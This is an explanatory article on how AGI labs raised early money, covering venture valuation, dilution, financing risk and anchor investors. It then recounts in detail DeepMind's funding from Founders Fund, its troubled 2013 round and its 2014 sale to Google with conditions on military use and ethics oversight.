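# How AGI Labs Raised Their First Money: Anchor Investors, Mission Pitches and Investor Motives

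## How venture funding works, and why an AGI lab is hard to fund

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Since 2010, the founders of a handful of companies, including DeepMind in London and OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, have asked other people to pay for building one. When they first asked, they had no product to sell and no firm date for one. Some of the early money came as donations, but the more usual place to look was venture capital, which buys shares in young companies too risky for a bank to lend to. An AGI lab fits the usual practices and financial calculations of venture capital badly in some ways and surprisingly well in others.

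### A round, step by step

A young company raises money by selling new shares in separate rounds, starting with a seed round or a Series A and continuing with Series B, C and so on. Each round begins with a pitch, in which most founders can point to early customers or at least a prototype. The founder of an AGI lab usually has only a mission pitch, a case for investment based on a long-term scientific or social goal.

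An investor persuaded by the pitch offers a term sheet, a short document that sets the share price and the rights attached to the shares. The investor whose price and terms the founders accept becomes the lead investor, who usually puts in the largest sum and does most of the checking. Others then join on the lead's terms, forming a syndicate. In *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, Hsu (2004) found that syndicates made 65% of the offers that start-ups in his survey accepted. At the closing, everyone signs the contracts, the investors send the money and the company issues the shares.

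The price is stated as a pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new money goes in. Suppose the founders own all 8 million shares of a company and agree on a pre-money valuation of $8 million, or $1 a share. An investor who puts in $2 million gets 2 million new shares. The company's post-money valuation is now $10 million, the investor owns 20% of it, and the founders' stake has dropped from 100% to 80% even though they sold no shares. This drop is called dilution, and it happens each time the company issues new shares to investors. If the company later raises $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million, the new investors get 20%, the first investor's stake falls to 16% and the founders' to 64%. Nobody is poorer on paper, since the first investor's 16% of a $50 million company is worth $8 million, four times the original investment.

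For a company with no revenue, the $8 million comes more from bargaining than from calculation. The other terms matter too. Venture investors often take convertible preferred stock. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) explain in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that this stock lets investors claim their money back from whatever a failed company has left, or swap into ordinary shares if the company does well.

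### Ten years and a few large wins

Venture capital firms mostly invest other people's money, which they raise from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. Each fund generally has a fixed life of about ten years. In that time the partners have to choose companies, support them and reach an exit, meaning a sale or stock-market listing that turns the shares into cash. If a founder expects the work to take twenty years, the fund may need to sell its shares halfway through.

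Venture investors can accept a high failure rate because a few large wins can make up for many losses. Kerr and colleagues found that, of US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money put in, but they produced about half of all gross returns (partly an estimate, because many exit values are missing). In the best-known win of the period, the venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999. By the time it sold its stake in 2005, the investment was worth over $4 billion, or 320 times its cost.

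Investors also can't predict the winners with much skill. At one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.1 between the scores partners gave companies at the first investment and the eventual returns. Investors can therefore accept a portfolio full of failures, but they need every company in it to have some chance of becoming enormous, which a mission pitch at least offers.

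### What a 1% chance is worth

Suppose the lab that sold 20% of itself for $2 million has a 1% chance of becoming worth $10 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected value of the investor's stake is 1% of 20% of $10 billion, which is $20 million, or ten times the investment. On these figures, an investor should fund the lab even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

But the lab will need more money before it gets there. If it raises five more rounds and sells a 20% stake in each, the first investor's 20% shrinks to about 6.6%. The payoff also comes late, so an investor who wants an expected return of 20% a year has to divide it by about 2.5 to get its present value if it is five years away, and by about 6.2 if it is ten.

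| Assumption | Value today of the $2 million stake |
|---|---|
| No later rounds, immediate payoff | $20 million |
| Five later rounds, immediate payoff | $6.6 million |
| Five later rounds, payoff in five years | $2.6 million |
| Five later rounds, payoff in ten years | $1.1 million |

By the last row, the bargain has become a bad investment, even though the chance of success is the same. To break even over ten years, the investor would need the lab to be worth about $19 billion rather than $10 billion.

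A believer in AGI could reply that $10 billion is far too low. If the prize is $100 billion, the figure in the last row rises to nearly $11 million. But if a sceptic then puts the chance at one in a thousand, it falls back to $1.1 million. The case depends on two numbers that nobody can check, which is probably why investors with the same spreadsheet could come to opposite decisions about the same lab.

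Investors usually deal with this problem by paying for a test first. Kerr and colleagues give an example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of paying $10,000. Its expected value is $100, less than its cost, so nobody should fund it. But suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project would be worth $890 more than it costs, so the experiment is worth paying for at any price below $89 (a tenth of $890). Venture investors do much the same when they pay in stages and tie each payment to a milestone.

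It is unclear what the equivalent of the $89 test would be for AGI. A lab can show a program that has learned a game or writes passable text, but two competent people may disagree about how much this changes the odds of achieving general intelligence, and a more convincing demonstration may cost a large part of what the whole project would. Venture capital has also moved away from this kind of project. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, by Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, describes a shift towards small cheques for many start-ups whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply. The share of complex technologies, where first experiments cost more and reveal less, has fallen.

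Costly science can still attract venture money if another company will buy the work before it is finished. Kerr and colleagues write that a biotech company that raises a drug's chance of success from 0.1% to 5% can sell the still-risky project to a pharmaceutical company, while clean-energy founders have far fewer such buyers. For an AI lab, the obvious buyers are the large technology companies. Their interest makes the lab easier to fund and an early sale more likely.

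### The danger that later investors will not appear

All these calculations assume that someone will fund the later rounds. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) defines financing risk as the possibility that future investors will refuse to fund a company even though its prospects are as good as before. The paper presents a mathematical model and uses a small example to show the mechanism.

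A firm needs $1 for an attempt that has a 50% chance of paying $4. If the attempt fails, another $1 buys a second attempt at the same odds, and after that the firm closes. Investors compete, so each gets a share just large enough to break even on average. The first investor knows there may be a second round, so they ask for two fifths of the firm, which drops to one fifth if that round happens. Their expected payoff is 80 cents from the first attempt and 20 cents from the second, which together equal the dollar they invested.

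Now suppose the first investor is sure nobody will fund a second try. Two fifths of the firm is then worth only 80 cents, so the investor has to ask for half. This imaginary firm can still raise money on those terms, because its first try might succeed. A lab that expects to need several rounds before it has anything to sell is in a worse position, because if nobody funds the second round, the first investor's share is worth almost nothing, however large it is.

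Founders can protect themselves against financing risk by raising more at the start. But investors then give up part of their option to stop after a bad result, and that option is worth most in the most experimental companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that financing risk harms those companies most, and that very new technologies may need a "hot" market to get started at all. The billion-dollar first rounds that some AI founders have raised since 2024 are an extreme example of this tradeoff.

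There is evidence that investors take larger risks when the venture market is busy. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. They compared a fairly busy quarter for first investments (the 75th percentile) with a fairly quiet one (the 25th). A start-up funded in the busy quarter had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, against 20% for one funded in the quiet quarter. But if it reached the stock market, its value on the first day was $54 million higher. Merely choosing worse companies would explain the extra bankruptcies, but probably not the higher values.

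Busy quarters may simply be when risky inventions come along. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Institutions tend to give to both kinds of fund at once, so this money predicts how much venture capital is available but has little to do with new inventions. The pattern held and grew stronger. The method assumes that buyout fundraising is unrelated to how risky inventions will be two years later, which is plausible but hard to prove. If the result is right, when a lab's founders sought money may have mattered nearly as much as their pitch.

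### Why one anchor can fill a round

An anchor investor is a backer whose early commitment makes others willing to commit. Suppose a lab needs $10 million to hire a team and run its first serious experiments. One possible lead is considering $4 million. Six other investors like the founders and would put in $1 million each, but only if a credible lead signs. The lab therefore gets the full $10 million if the lead signs and nothing if the lead declines, even though the other six wanted to invest. If the lead commits but pulls out before the closing, the other six are likely to leave too.

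Each of the six is acting sensibly, because $1 million alone would pay for only a tenth of a plan that is worth little unless the lab can complete it. A lead with a large fund may also pay for part of the next round, which lowers the financing risk for the other investors in this one.

People who raise money for a living also describe investors waiting for one another. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote that the question founders hear most often from investors is "who else is investing?" and that other investors' opinions are by far the biggest influence on what an investor thinks of a start-up (Graham, 2010). Investors would like to wait, because they learn more about a young company every week, but they fear losing the deal. Graham (2013) says they therefore hold off as long as they can, and once some of them act, the rest have to. Tam (2020), writing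 for Y Combinator, repeats his advice that founders treat "I want to invest in you, but I don't lead" as a no that turns into a yes if the deal becomes popular.

Founders of small companies can get round this by taking money from each investor as it comes, on a convertible note (a loan that turns into shares at a later round) or a SAFE (a similar agreement without the debt). Hustle Fund's *What Does "I'm Committed If There's a Lead" Actually Mean?* (2026) recommends this over waiting for the perfect lead, and gives $200,000 in hand as an example of progress that changes the next conversation with an investor. This is good advice for a company that can do something useful with $200,000, but much less useful to a lab that needs at least $10 million.

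The anchor effect was weaker in one large test than Graham's account would suggest. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, ran a randomised experiment on AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors. They sent nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 active early-stage investors and randomly varied what each email revealed about a start-up. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to the names of existing lead investors. Only the least experienced investors responded to every kind of information.

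This counts against the idea that experienced investors simply copy one another, but it is less relevant to the lab in the example. Replying to an email is a much smaller commitment than investing. The six investors in the example already liked the team but had no assurance that the round would be large enough to matter, and the experiment did not test the effect of such assurance.

Hsu studied what founders will give up for a well-regarded investor. He surveyed start-ups that had applied to an MIT business course and found 51 that had received more than one offer for their first professional round, with 148 offers between them. Only 43% of the 51 took the offer with the highest valuation. An offer from a venture firm with above-median experience in the start-up's industry had roughly three times the odds of acceptance, and such firms paid 10% to 14% less for the shares. Hsu could detect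 this discount only by comparing rival offers to the same company. When he looked only at accepted deals, experienced investors seemed to pay more, presumably because they were backing better companies.

Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* describes a software company that turned down its highest offer, a $20 million valuation from a fund with nine earlier deals in its field. It accepted a $12.5 million valuation from a fund with 33. Every offer would have raised about $8 million, so the founders sold about 39% of their company when they could have sold 29%.

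Hsu's start-ups were mostly in Massachusetts, and most raised money in the boom of 1998 to 2000, when investors were competing for deals, so the exact discount may not apply at other times. He also could not tell whether founders were paying for the investor's name or for the investor's help. A later experiment by Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?*, isolated the effect of the name. It randomly varied whether job seekers on AngelList's recruitment site were told that a top-tier investor had backed a start-up. The same start-up drew significantly more interest when they were told, and the effect was stronger for younger companies. News of a recent funding round had no effect. An AGI lab has to win over a small number of sought-after researchers before it has achieved anything, so a top-tier investor's name could be worth more to it than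 a better price for its shares.

### What investors want and what they can do

Financial return is only one of the reasons people have had for backing AGI labs. Six motives recur:

- Financial return: the investor expects to sell the shares for far more than they cost.
- A contrarian thesis: the investor thinks that most people wrongly dismiss AGI and that the shares are cheap for that reason.
- Influence over safety: the investor fears what AGI might do and wants a say in how the lab builds it.
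- Rivalry: the investor wants a strong competitor to some other lab.
- Sales of computing: a chip or cloud company expects the lab to spend much of the money on its products.
- National interest: a government, or a fund close to one, wants the lab and its skills at home.

Most investors have had more than one of these motives, and the one they gave at the time may differ from the one in a later memoir or court filing.

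An investor who wants to change what a lab does has several means, some much stronger than others. Shares usually carry votes, but an investor with 20% loses any vote against founders who hold the other 80% and agree with each other. A board seat can be worth more, because directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A board observer may attend meetings and speak but has no vote. The investment contract may also let an investor veto certain decisions, such as a sale of the company or an issue of shares with better rights than the existing ones, but a veto doesn't let the investor tell researchers what to work on. Founders don't have to follow an investor's advice, though they may listen closely to someone whose reputation helped attract other investors.

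Kerr and colleagues describe venture investors using their formal rights to replace chief executives and to push companies to change direction when the first plan fails. But investors don't need a contractual right to withhold the next round of funding, and a donor or a supplier of computing can have similar power without owning shares. This power is greatest when a lab has a few months' cash left and only one willing backer, and it shrinks as soon as a second backer appears.

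## How DeepMind won its first investor, 2010

DeepMind was one of the first companies to ask venture investors to fund work on AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in September 2010, when computers could barely recognise a cat in a photograph. Most accounts of its fundraising come from Hassabis or from the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The investors who turned the founders down have said much less in public, so these accounts mostly reflect the views of those who succeeded.

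### What the founders claimed

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at University College London, where Hassabis had just finished a PhD on the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory. According to tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby's book, his best-known finding was that patients with a damaged hippocampus, who were already known to suffer from amnesia, also could not imagine new experiences. He took this as a hint about how to build an intelligent machine. If the brain uses the same machinery to remember the past and simulate possible futures, a program that only recognised patterns in old data would be missing something important.

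Legg came to the subject from mathematics. His 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, built on AIXI, a theoretical agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it needs infinite computing power, but it gave Legg a mathematical definition of general intelligence that a real program might approximate.

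The company's scientific claim, which drew on both lines of work, was that the brain shows a general learner is possible, and that studying it could help researchers find algorithms that learn from experience and handle tasks nobody has programmed them for. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a conference talk called "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI" (DeepMind, 2019). Systems neuroscience studies how networks of brain cells produce abilities such as memory. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

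DeepMind used games as its testing ground, which gave a program a clear score and let it practise thousands of times at little cost. A single method that learns many different games must also be general to some degree. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis calls games "just our training domain" for algorithms meant for real-world problems. Games also gave investors the closest thing available to a cheap early experiment.

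The timetable was long and vague. In a 2009 lecture, Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive around 2030. Hassabis said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) that he hadn't known whether it could be done in his lifetime. A venture fund would probably have to sell its shares before anyone knew whether the technology would work. Investors also had to consider Legg's warning that it might be catastrophic. In 2011, he called AI his "number one risk for this century".

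### Why almost everyone declined

"Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis later recalled. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a blog post by an angel investor who looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year, quotes him and argues that the refusals were much more reasonable than they now seem, since DeepMind had no product and no revenue. AI research had also been through two "winters", when funding dried up after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and most computer scientists were sceptical of anyone who talked seriously about AGI.

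The founders' records gave investors more to worry about. Hassabis had been a chess master at 13 and, while still in his teens, had helped write *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold millions of copies. But his first company, Elixir Studios, set out to make a game that simulated a country with about a million citizens. After five years, it released a game set in one city, and it closed in 2005. According to tianpan.co's summary, his engineers had stopped telling him what they couldn't do, and he later said that a leader can "over-inspire people". An investor in 2010 could reasonably have wondered whether he was making the same mistake with AGI on a larger scale.

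Suleyman had no technical training. He had left Oxford at 19, co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. He knew Hassabis through his best friend, Hassabis's younger brother. He brought skills in negotiating and running organisations that the two scientists lacked, but these would have done little to reassure anyone who doubted the science.

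Investors in London were not much help either. When Hassabis tried to raise money there for Elixir in the late 1990s, one self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. Mallaby told this story at a book launch recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*.

Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis came to finding a serious backer for DeepMind was David Gammon, an eccentric financier. Gammon was open to the idea because he saw "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and thought of the work as finding God's algorithm, according to a passage from Mallaby's book that Ferriss reads aloud in the podcast interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*.

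### One minute with Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel had co-founded PayPal and then the San Francisco venture firm Founders Fund. He also backed the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Legg already knew people in this circle. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes a passage in which Mallaby says Hassabis was never part of it.

According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, another account of the biography, Legg brought Hassabis to the 2010 summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whose institute helped start the conference. Yudkowsky then introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel.

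Hassabis met Thiel in August 2010 at Thiel's house in California, after the conference. According to a news report copied on Coggle, Hassabis told *The Sunday Times* that he had "literally one minute" with Thiel, among hundreds of guests who nearly all had something to pitch, and that he had spent months planning how to use that minute. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that he told *The New York Times* he had prepared for a year.

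Hassabis had found in his research that Thiel played chess as a junior, so he talked about bishops and knights instead of the company. Players usually value the two pieces equally, but a bishop can move far along the diagonals and never leaves squares of its own colour, while a knight moves only a short distance but can eventually reach any square. When one player swaps a bishop for a knight, the two sides have different strengths, and Hassabis argued that the resulting tension makes the game so rich. Thiel hadn't thought of it quite like that, and he invited Hassabis back.

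Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman gave the real pitch the next day. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis said that Thiel decided to invest during that first meeting. But Mallaby told Ferriss that partners at Founders Fund objected to the location and that one partner, Luke Nosek, pushed the deal through. Both accounts could be true if Thiel decided that day and his firm took longer.

Hassabis's chess remark about bishops has become the famous part of the story, perhaps because he tells it so well. It probably got him the second meeting, but he also had an introduction from someone Thiel knew and a talk on the summit's programme, advantages that most of the other guests with something to pitch lacked. Nosek also kept arguing for the company afterwards, and the remark alone would not have made him do so.

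### How much Founders Fund paid

Accounts differ on the size of the first investment. tianpan.co reports £1.4 million, which it converts to about $1.85 million. Business Insider, following *The New York Times*, reports about $2.25 million, and Mallaby says $2 million in interviews.

The £1.4 million and $2.25 million figures almost certainly describe the same investment. The dollar conversion on tianpan.co implies a rate of about $1.32 to the pound, which is typical of the 2020s. In 2010 the pound averaged about $1.55, which makes £1.4 million worth about $2.17 million. At about $1.60, which the pound reached at times that autumn, it was worth $2.24 million. Rounding could also explain the difference, since just under £1.45 million at the average rate is almost exactly $2.25 million.

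Mallaby told Ferriss that the money bought half of the company at a valuation of $4 million, which must be the post-money figure. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he called the price derisively small and said it was low because DeepMind had no "plan B", as nobody else would fund an AI start-up so far from its first product.

### Why Thiel and Nosek said yes

Thiel liked investments that other people thought foolish, and the *Book review* on LessWrong reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was so clearly contrarian. He ran Founders Fund on the same principle. Most venture partnerships vote on deals, but according to the passage that Ferriss read from the biography, Thiel avoided voting because he thought it would fill the portfolio with companies nobody objected to and leave out the improbable winners. He preferred to let a partner with strong conviction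 go ahead.

Thiel told Mallaby that most people have one company inside them, and that Hassabis's was the one that would build AGI. On this view, the company was only a means of building AGI, and Hassabis would happily have done the work at a university if one could have supported it. Venture investors often look for founders like this because they expect them to keep going when an ordinary businessperson would quit. But a founder who cares only about AGI may also be reluctant to build anything that can be sold sooner.

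Mallaby describes Thiel as interested but keeping his distance. Nosek, an early member of the PayPal team, was more enthusiastic. He had pushed Founders Fund to keep increasing its investment in Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and by 2010 he was looking for the next Musk. He championed DeepMind within the firm, and kept supporting it when the other partners grew sceptical of the larger sums DeepMind later needed.

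Founders Fund seems to have invested mainly because of a contrarian thesis, the chance of an enormous return, and one partner's strong belief in one founder. The $2.25 million it invested was small enough that it did not need to think AGI was likely.

### Staying in London

Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. In Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Hassabis said Thiel believed that the area had an almost mythical power and that nobody could create a big, successful technology company anywhere else. Hassabis also said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States before. Business Insider says only that DeepMind was one of his first investments outside Silicon Valley's orbit. AI Book Review reports that Thiel compared investing in AI in the UK to investing in Cambodia, though it is not clear when he said this.

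Hassabis argued for London mainly because a lab there could recruit excellent researchers from Europe's universities with much less competition than one in California. He also wanted distance from investors who expected revenue plans and quarterly milestones, and he wanted to prove that someone could build a company based on deep science in Britain. The hiring argument should have appealed to a contrarian, since it meant hiring talented people whom others had overlooked.

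Nosek dealt with the practical objection by promising to fly to London for board meetings. Mallaby says that Nosek came back from each visit excited, while his partners in California, who had not spent the day with Hassabis, remained doubtful.

### What the shares could and could not decide

Nosek took a seat on DeepMind's board. A company spokesperson told Pulse that the founders "always held a board majority", so together they could outvote him. These were generous terms for founders with no other offer. One likely reason is that Thiel doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of his partners' time and believed that start-ups should be left to succeed or fail on their own.

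The best evidence on ownership is the annual return that DeepMind filed at Companies House, the UK's company register. Pulse gives the shareholdings at the time of the sale to Google in January 2014:

| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
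| Elon Musk (through a trust) | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Everyone else | 6,371,137 | 38.8% |
| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% |

The article's opening claim that Founders Fund owned more shares than all three founders is true only of each founder separately. Together, the founders had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7% of the company.

The figures also make it somewhat doubtful that Founders Fund got half of DeepMind in 2010, though "half" may just be a round number. If the three founders held the same 5.04 million shares then, and Founders Fund already held all of its 4.49 million, its stake would have been at most 47%. It bought more shares in later rounds, so its first stake was probably smaller, unless the founders later received extra shares or Founders Fund sold some.

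Under UK company law, shareholders can dismiss a director with more than half the votes cast and change the company's constitution with at least three quarters. Assuming one vote per share, Founders Fund could block a constitutional change on its own with its 27.4%. To remove a founder from the board, it would have needed the support of more than half the shares that neither it nor the founders held. The founders also lacked a majority, but they needed slightly fewer of those other shares to reach one.

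Founders Fund could not choose the research, because the directors decided whom to hire and what to work on, and the founders controlled the board. It had more power over a sale, because a buyer who wanted the whole company would need Founders Fund's shares. A private agreement could have added a veto or forced small shareholders to join a sale, but an annual return doesn't include such agreements. Founders Fund also had power over the next round of funding, because it could decline to lead it, as it eventually did.

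Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has said that he did not take part in DeepMind's first round, although people sometimes name him alongside Thiel as one of the two investors who funded the company from the start. His investment fund joined in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, or roughly 160,000 shares. Musk probably also invested after the first round, since Mallaby says that Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded them both.

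## How DeepMind lost its lead investor and sold to Google, 2012–2014

By late 2012 DeepMind needed far more than the roughly $2 million Founders Fund had first invested. It was hiring researchers from some of the world's best PhD programmes and would have about fifty by 2013. The founders planned a $65 million third round, a Series C, led by Founders Fund. Founders Fund backed out, the round raised well under half its target, and by the end of January 2014 Google owned DeepMind. DeepMind's own accounts make it hard to believe the common story that it had to sell simply because no investor would wait for it.

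### The third round

Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board, had often promised Hassabis that the firm would lead the next round. Then he phoned Hassabis and Suleyman to say his partners had decided against it. In the interview with Ferriss, Mallaby says the firm pulled out at the last minute.

A refusal from an existing investor does more damage than one from an outsider. Founders Fund had owned shares for about two years and had a partner in every board meeting, so other investors could reasonably wonder what it knew that they didn't.

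Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, the founder of Horizons Ventures, which invests the private fortune of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. She had met Hassabis in 2012 and was more interested in the science than in a list of future products. DeepMind had offered her $2.5 million of the round, but she had wanted more, and she now put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, between four and five times its first investment. The round closed at just over $25 million, with about nine tenths of it coming from Chau and Founders Fund.

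Chau had become the anchor investor in a much smaller round. She may also have been able to wait longer for a return than Founders Fund, because Horizons had no outside institutions expecting their money back.

These amounts come from Mallaby's biography. He told Ferriss the same story without the figures, and other accounts differ on the date and the total. Some date Founders Fund's decision to pull out to late 2012, others to late 2013. The Companies House filing list fits the earlier date better, because it records new shares on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December 2013. If the lead investor had pulled out in late 2013, DeepMind would already have issued most of these shares.

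The total DeepMind raised is less certain. *Two great recent startup stories*, a blog post that reconstructs the company's ownership, says it raised £2 million in its first round, £15 million in its second and £25 million (then about $39 million) in 2013.

DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) give its cash at the end of 2013 as £31,986,975, which allows a rough check on how much it raised that year. If the 2013 money came to only $25 million, or about £16 million, DeepMind had raised £33 million in total and spent barely £1 million of it, which can't be right for a company that had employed dozens of researchers. If the 2013 money came to £25 million, it had raised £42 million and spent about £10 million, which is much more plausible. Perhaps the $25 million arrived by June and the December issue of about 2.4 million shares brought in the rest, or someone may have confused pounds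 with dollars.

### Why Founders Fund would not lead

The best-supported explanation is price. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) lists 10,582,346 shares and gives the second-round price as £3.5237 each. At that price the company was worth about £37 million, or $59 million, roughly fifteen times the $4 million that Mallaby gives for 2010. The founders now wanted $65 million, more than the whole company had been worth in the second round.

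Investors paid an even higher price in the third round, somewhere between £5 and £6.50 a share, depending on which account of the total is right. That valued DeepMind at around £80 million (about $125 million). A 1% chance of becoming worth $10 billion is worth $100 million, before any allowance for delay or dilution. An investor who believed in those odds would therefore have considered DeepMind a bargain in 2010 but overpriced in 2013, even if they had lost no faith in Hassabis.

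Thiel also felt by late 2012 that the idea had become too mainstream. Very few people were then prepared to talk about AGI at all, but that autumn a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had recognised objects in photographs much better than any earlier program, and the large technology companies had noticed. For a contrarian investor, this objection was nearly the same as thinking the price was too high after it had risen fifteenfold.

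His partners worried more about revenue. Mallaby told Ferriss that they asked tougher questions as the cheques grew, particularly about whether there would be a product. Hassabis found this maddening. He thought AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, and that anyone who asked about a particular one had not understood what AGI meant. He may have been right, but his answer didn't help the partners estimate when they would get their money back.

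A fund's need for an exit within about ten years is a weaker explanation, because it applied just as much in 2010, when Founders Fund agreed to invest. A sale may also have been closer than the partners thought. MrWeb, a trade news site, cites a *Forbes* report that Google tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012.

The episode resembles the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, in which later investors refuse to fund a company even though its prospects haven't worsened. But DeepMind was also asking for a much larger sum at a much higher price, which could have put investors off. Nearly all the evidence about motives comes through Mallaby, and much of what he knows about the partners' doubts comes from people who were annoyed by them.

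### Google and Facebook

While the founders looked for money, the researchers developed a program that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. It stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, because learning from each moment as it happened had made earlier systems of this kind unstable. A December 2013 paper reported that, across seven games, the program beat earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three, with no changes to its design for any particular game. Investors in AGI had lacked this sort of cheap early test, but the paper appeared only after the third round had gone wrong.

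Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had heard about DeepMind partly because Elon Musk boasted to him about investing in it. In June 2013 Page and Hassabis went to Musk's birthday party at a rented castle in the Napa Valley. (One account puts the party in the autumn, but Musk's birthday is 28 June.) As they walked in the grounds, Page argued that Hassabis could spend most of his career building a company with enough computers to attempt AGI, and might still fail. Google already had the computers, so Page suggested that Hassabis use them if AGI was his goal.

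The argument persuaded Hassabis because Page accepted his mission as stated. An investor had to ask what DeepMind would sell, while Page could offer to fund the research and leave products to Google.

Facebook made a rival offer. Amin Zoufonoun, its head of corporate development, opened the talks, and Suleyman flew to California to negotiate. Facebook proposed a lower price per share than Google but large bonuses for the founders. Hassabis has said that Facebook offered more money, which is consistent with the lower share price if he meant money for the founders.

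The three founders held about 31% of DeepMind's shares and Founders Fund about 27%, so moving $100 million from the price paid for the shares into founders' bonuses would have made the founders about $69 million better off and Founders Fund about $27 million worse off. Hassabis turned down the offer that was better for him personally.

Demis Hassabis wanted a buyer who thought AI would matter more than other technologies, so he tested Mark Zuckerberg over dinner at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto. He talked about AI and then brought up virtual reality, augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg seemed equally excited by all of them. Zuckerberg later joked that Hassabis had used him to get a better deal from Google.

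Musk and Nosek also tried to raise money to keep DeepMind from selling to Google. Accounts differ on whether this became a real bid. In one, DeepMind rejected Musk's offer, while in another, the board never received a term sheet. Nosek took part even though his own firm had just declined to lead a $65 million round.

### How Google arrived at $650 million

Suleyman handled most of the bargaining. He avoided naming a price at first and talked about research budgets, computing and how many people DeepMind could hire. When asked whether DeepMind's backers would fight for its independence, he pointed to Thiel, Chau and Musk as billionaires who stood behind the company. He later admitted this was a bluff. The three had bought shares, but none of them had promised to fund another decade of research. The bluff was less risky than it sounds because DeepMind had enough cash to walk away from the talks.

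Google also wanted to assess the quality of DeepMind's work, so Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected the code. DeepMind had no customers or sales to examine, so a buyer could check little besides the code and the people who wrote it.

Don Harrison, Google's lead negotiator, then proposed valuing the company by its staff. He counted 30 to 40 core people at about $10 million each, for a total of $300 million to $400 million. This amounted to pricing the purchase as an expensive way to hire a team, with no separate value for the chance that the team would build AGI. Hassabis and Suleyman replied that the total was slightly less than half of what DeepMind was worth. Facebook's interest strengthened their position, and the final price was $650 million, or $16 million to $22 million per core person.

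News of the sale came out on 26 January 2014. Google confirmed it but gave no price, and MrWeb reported a range of $400 million to $500 million. *Two great recent startup stories* gives £400 million, which was then about $660 million and agrees with Mallaby's figure. Some of the lower reports may have come from someone mistakenly putting a dollar sign on the £400 million figure.

### The conditions

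Hassabis and Suleyman insisted on three conditions, and Google agreed to all of them. DeepMind would stay in London and control its own research, nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and an independent ethics and safety board would oversee how Google used that technology across the company.

Harrison had good reason to dislike these terms. A buyer can normally use what it has bought as it likes. The military ban ruled out a group of customers before anyone knew what the technology could do, and the ethics board would have given outsiders a say over Google's other businesses as well as DeepMind. Google also couldn't estimate how much it would be giving up, because the terms would matter most if DeepMind succeeded. But the founders had another bidder, and if Google refused, it could have lost the people, who were nearly all of what it was buying.

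It was much less clear who could make Google keep its promises. According to the accounts, the three founders and Jaan Tallinn all resigned as directors on 24 January 2014, and three new directors, presumably chosen by Google, joined the same day. Tallinn, an investor with strong views on safety, had been able to take part in DeepMind's decisions as a director despite holding only about 1% of the shares. After the sale, no outside shareholders remained to object. The founders could threaten to leave or appeal to Page.

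The ethics board met once, and Google never published its membership. The company's general AI principles later replaced the board. The military ban also weakened over time. DeepMind researchers circulated a letter against military contracts in 2024, and Fortune reported in May 2026 that UK staff had voted to unionise over military work, amid anger over a deal with the Pentagon.

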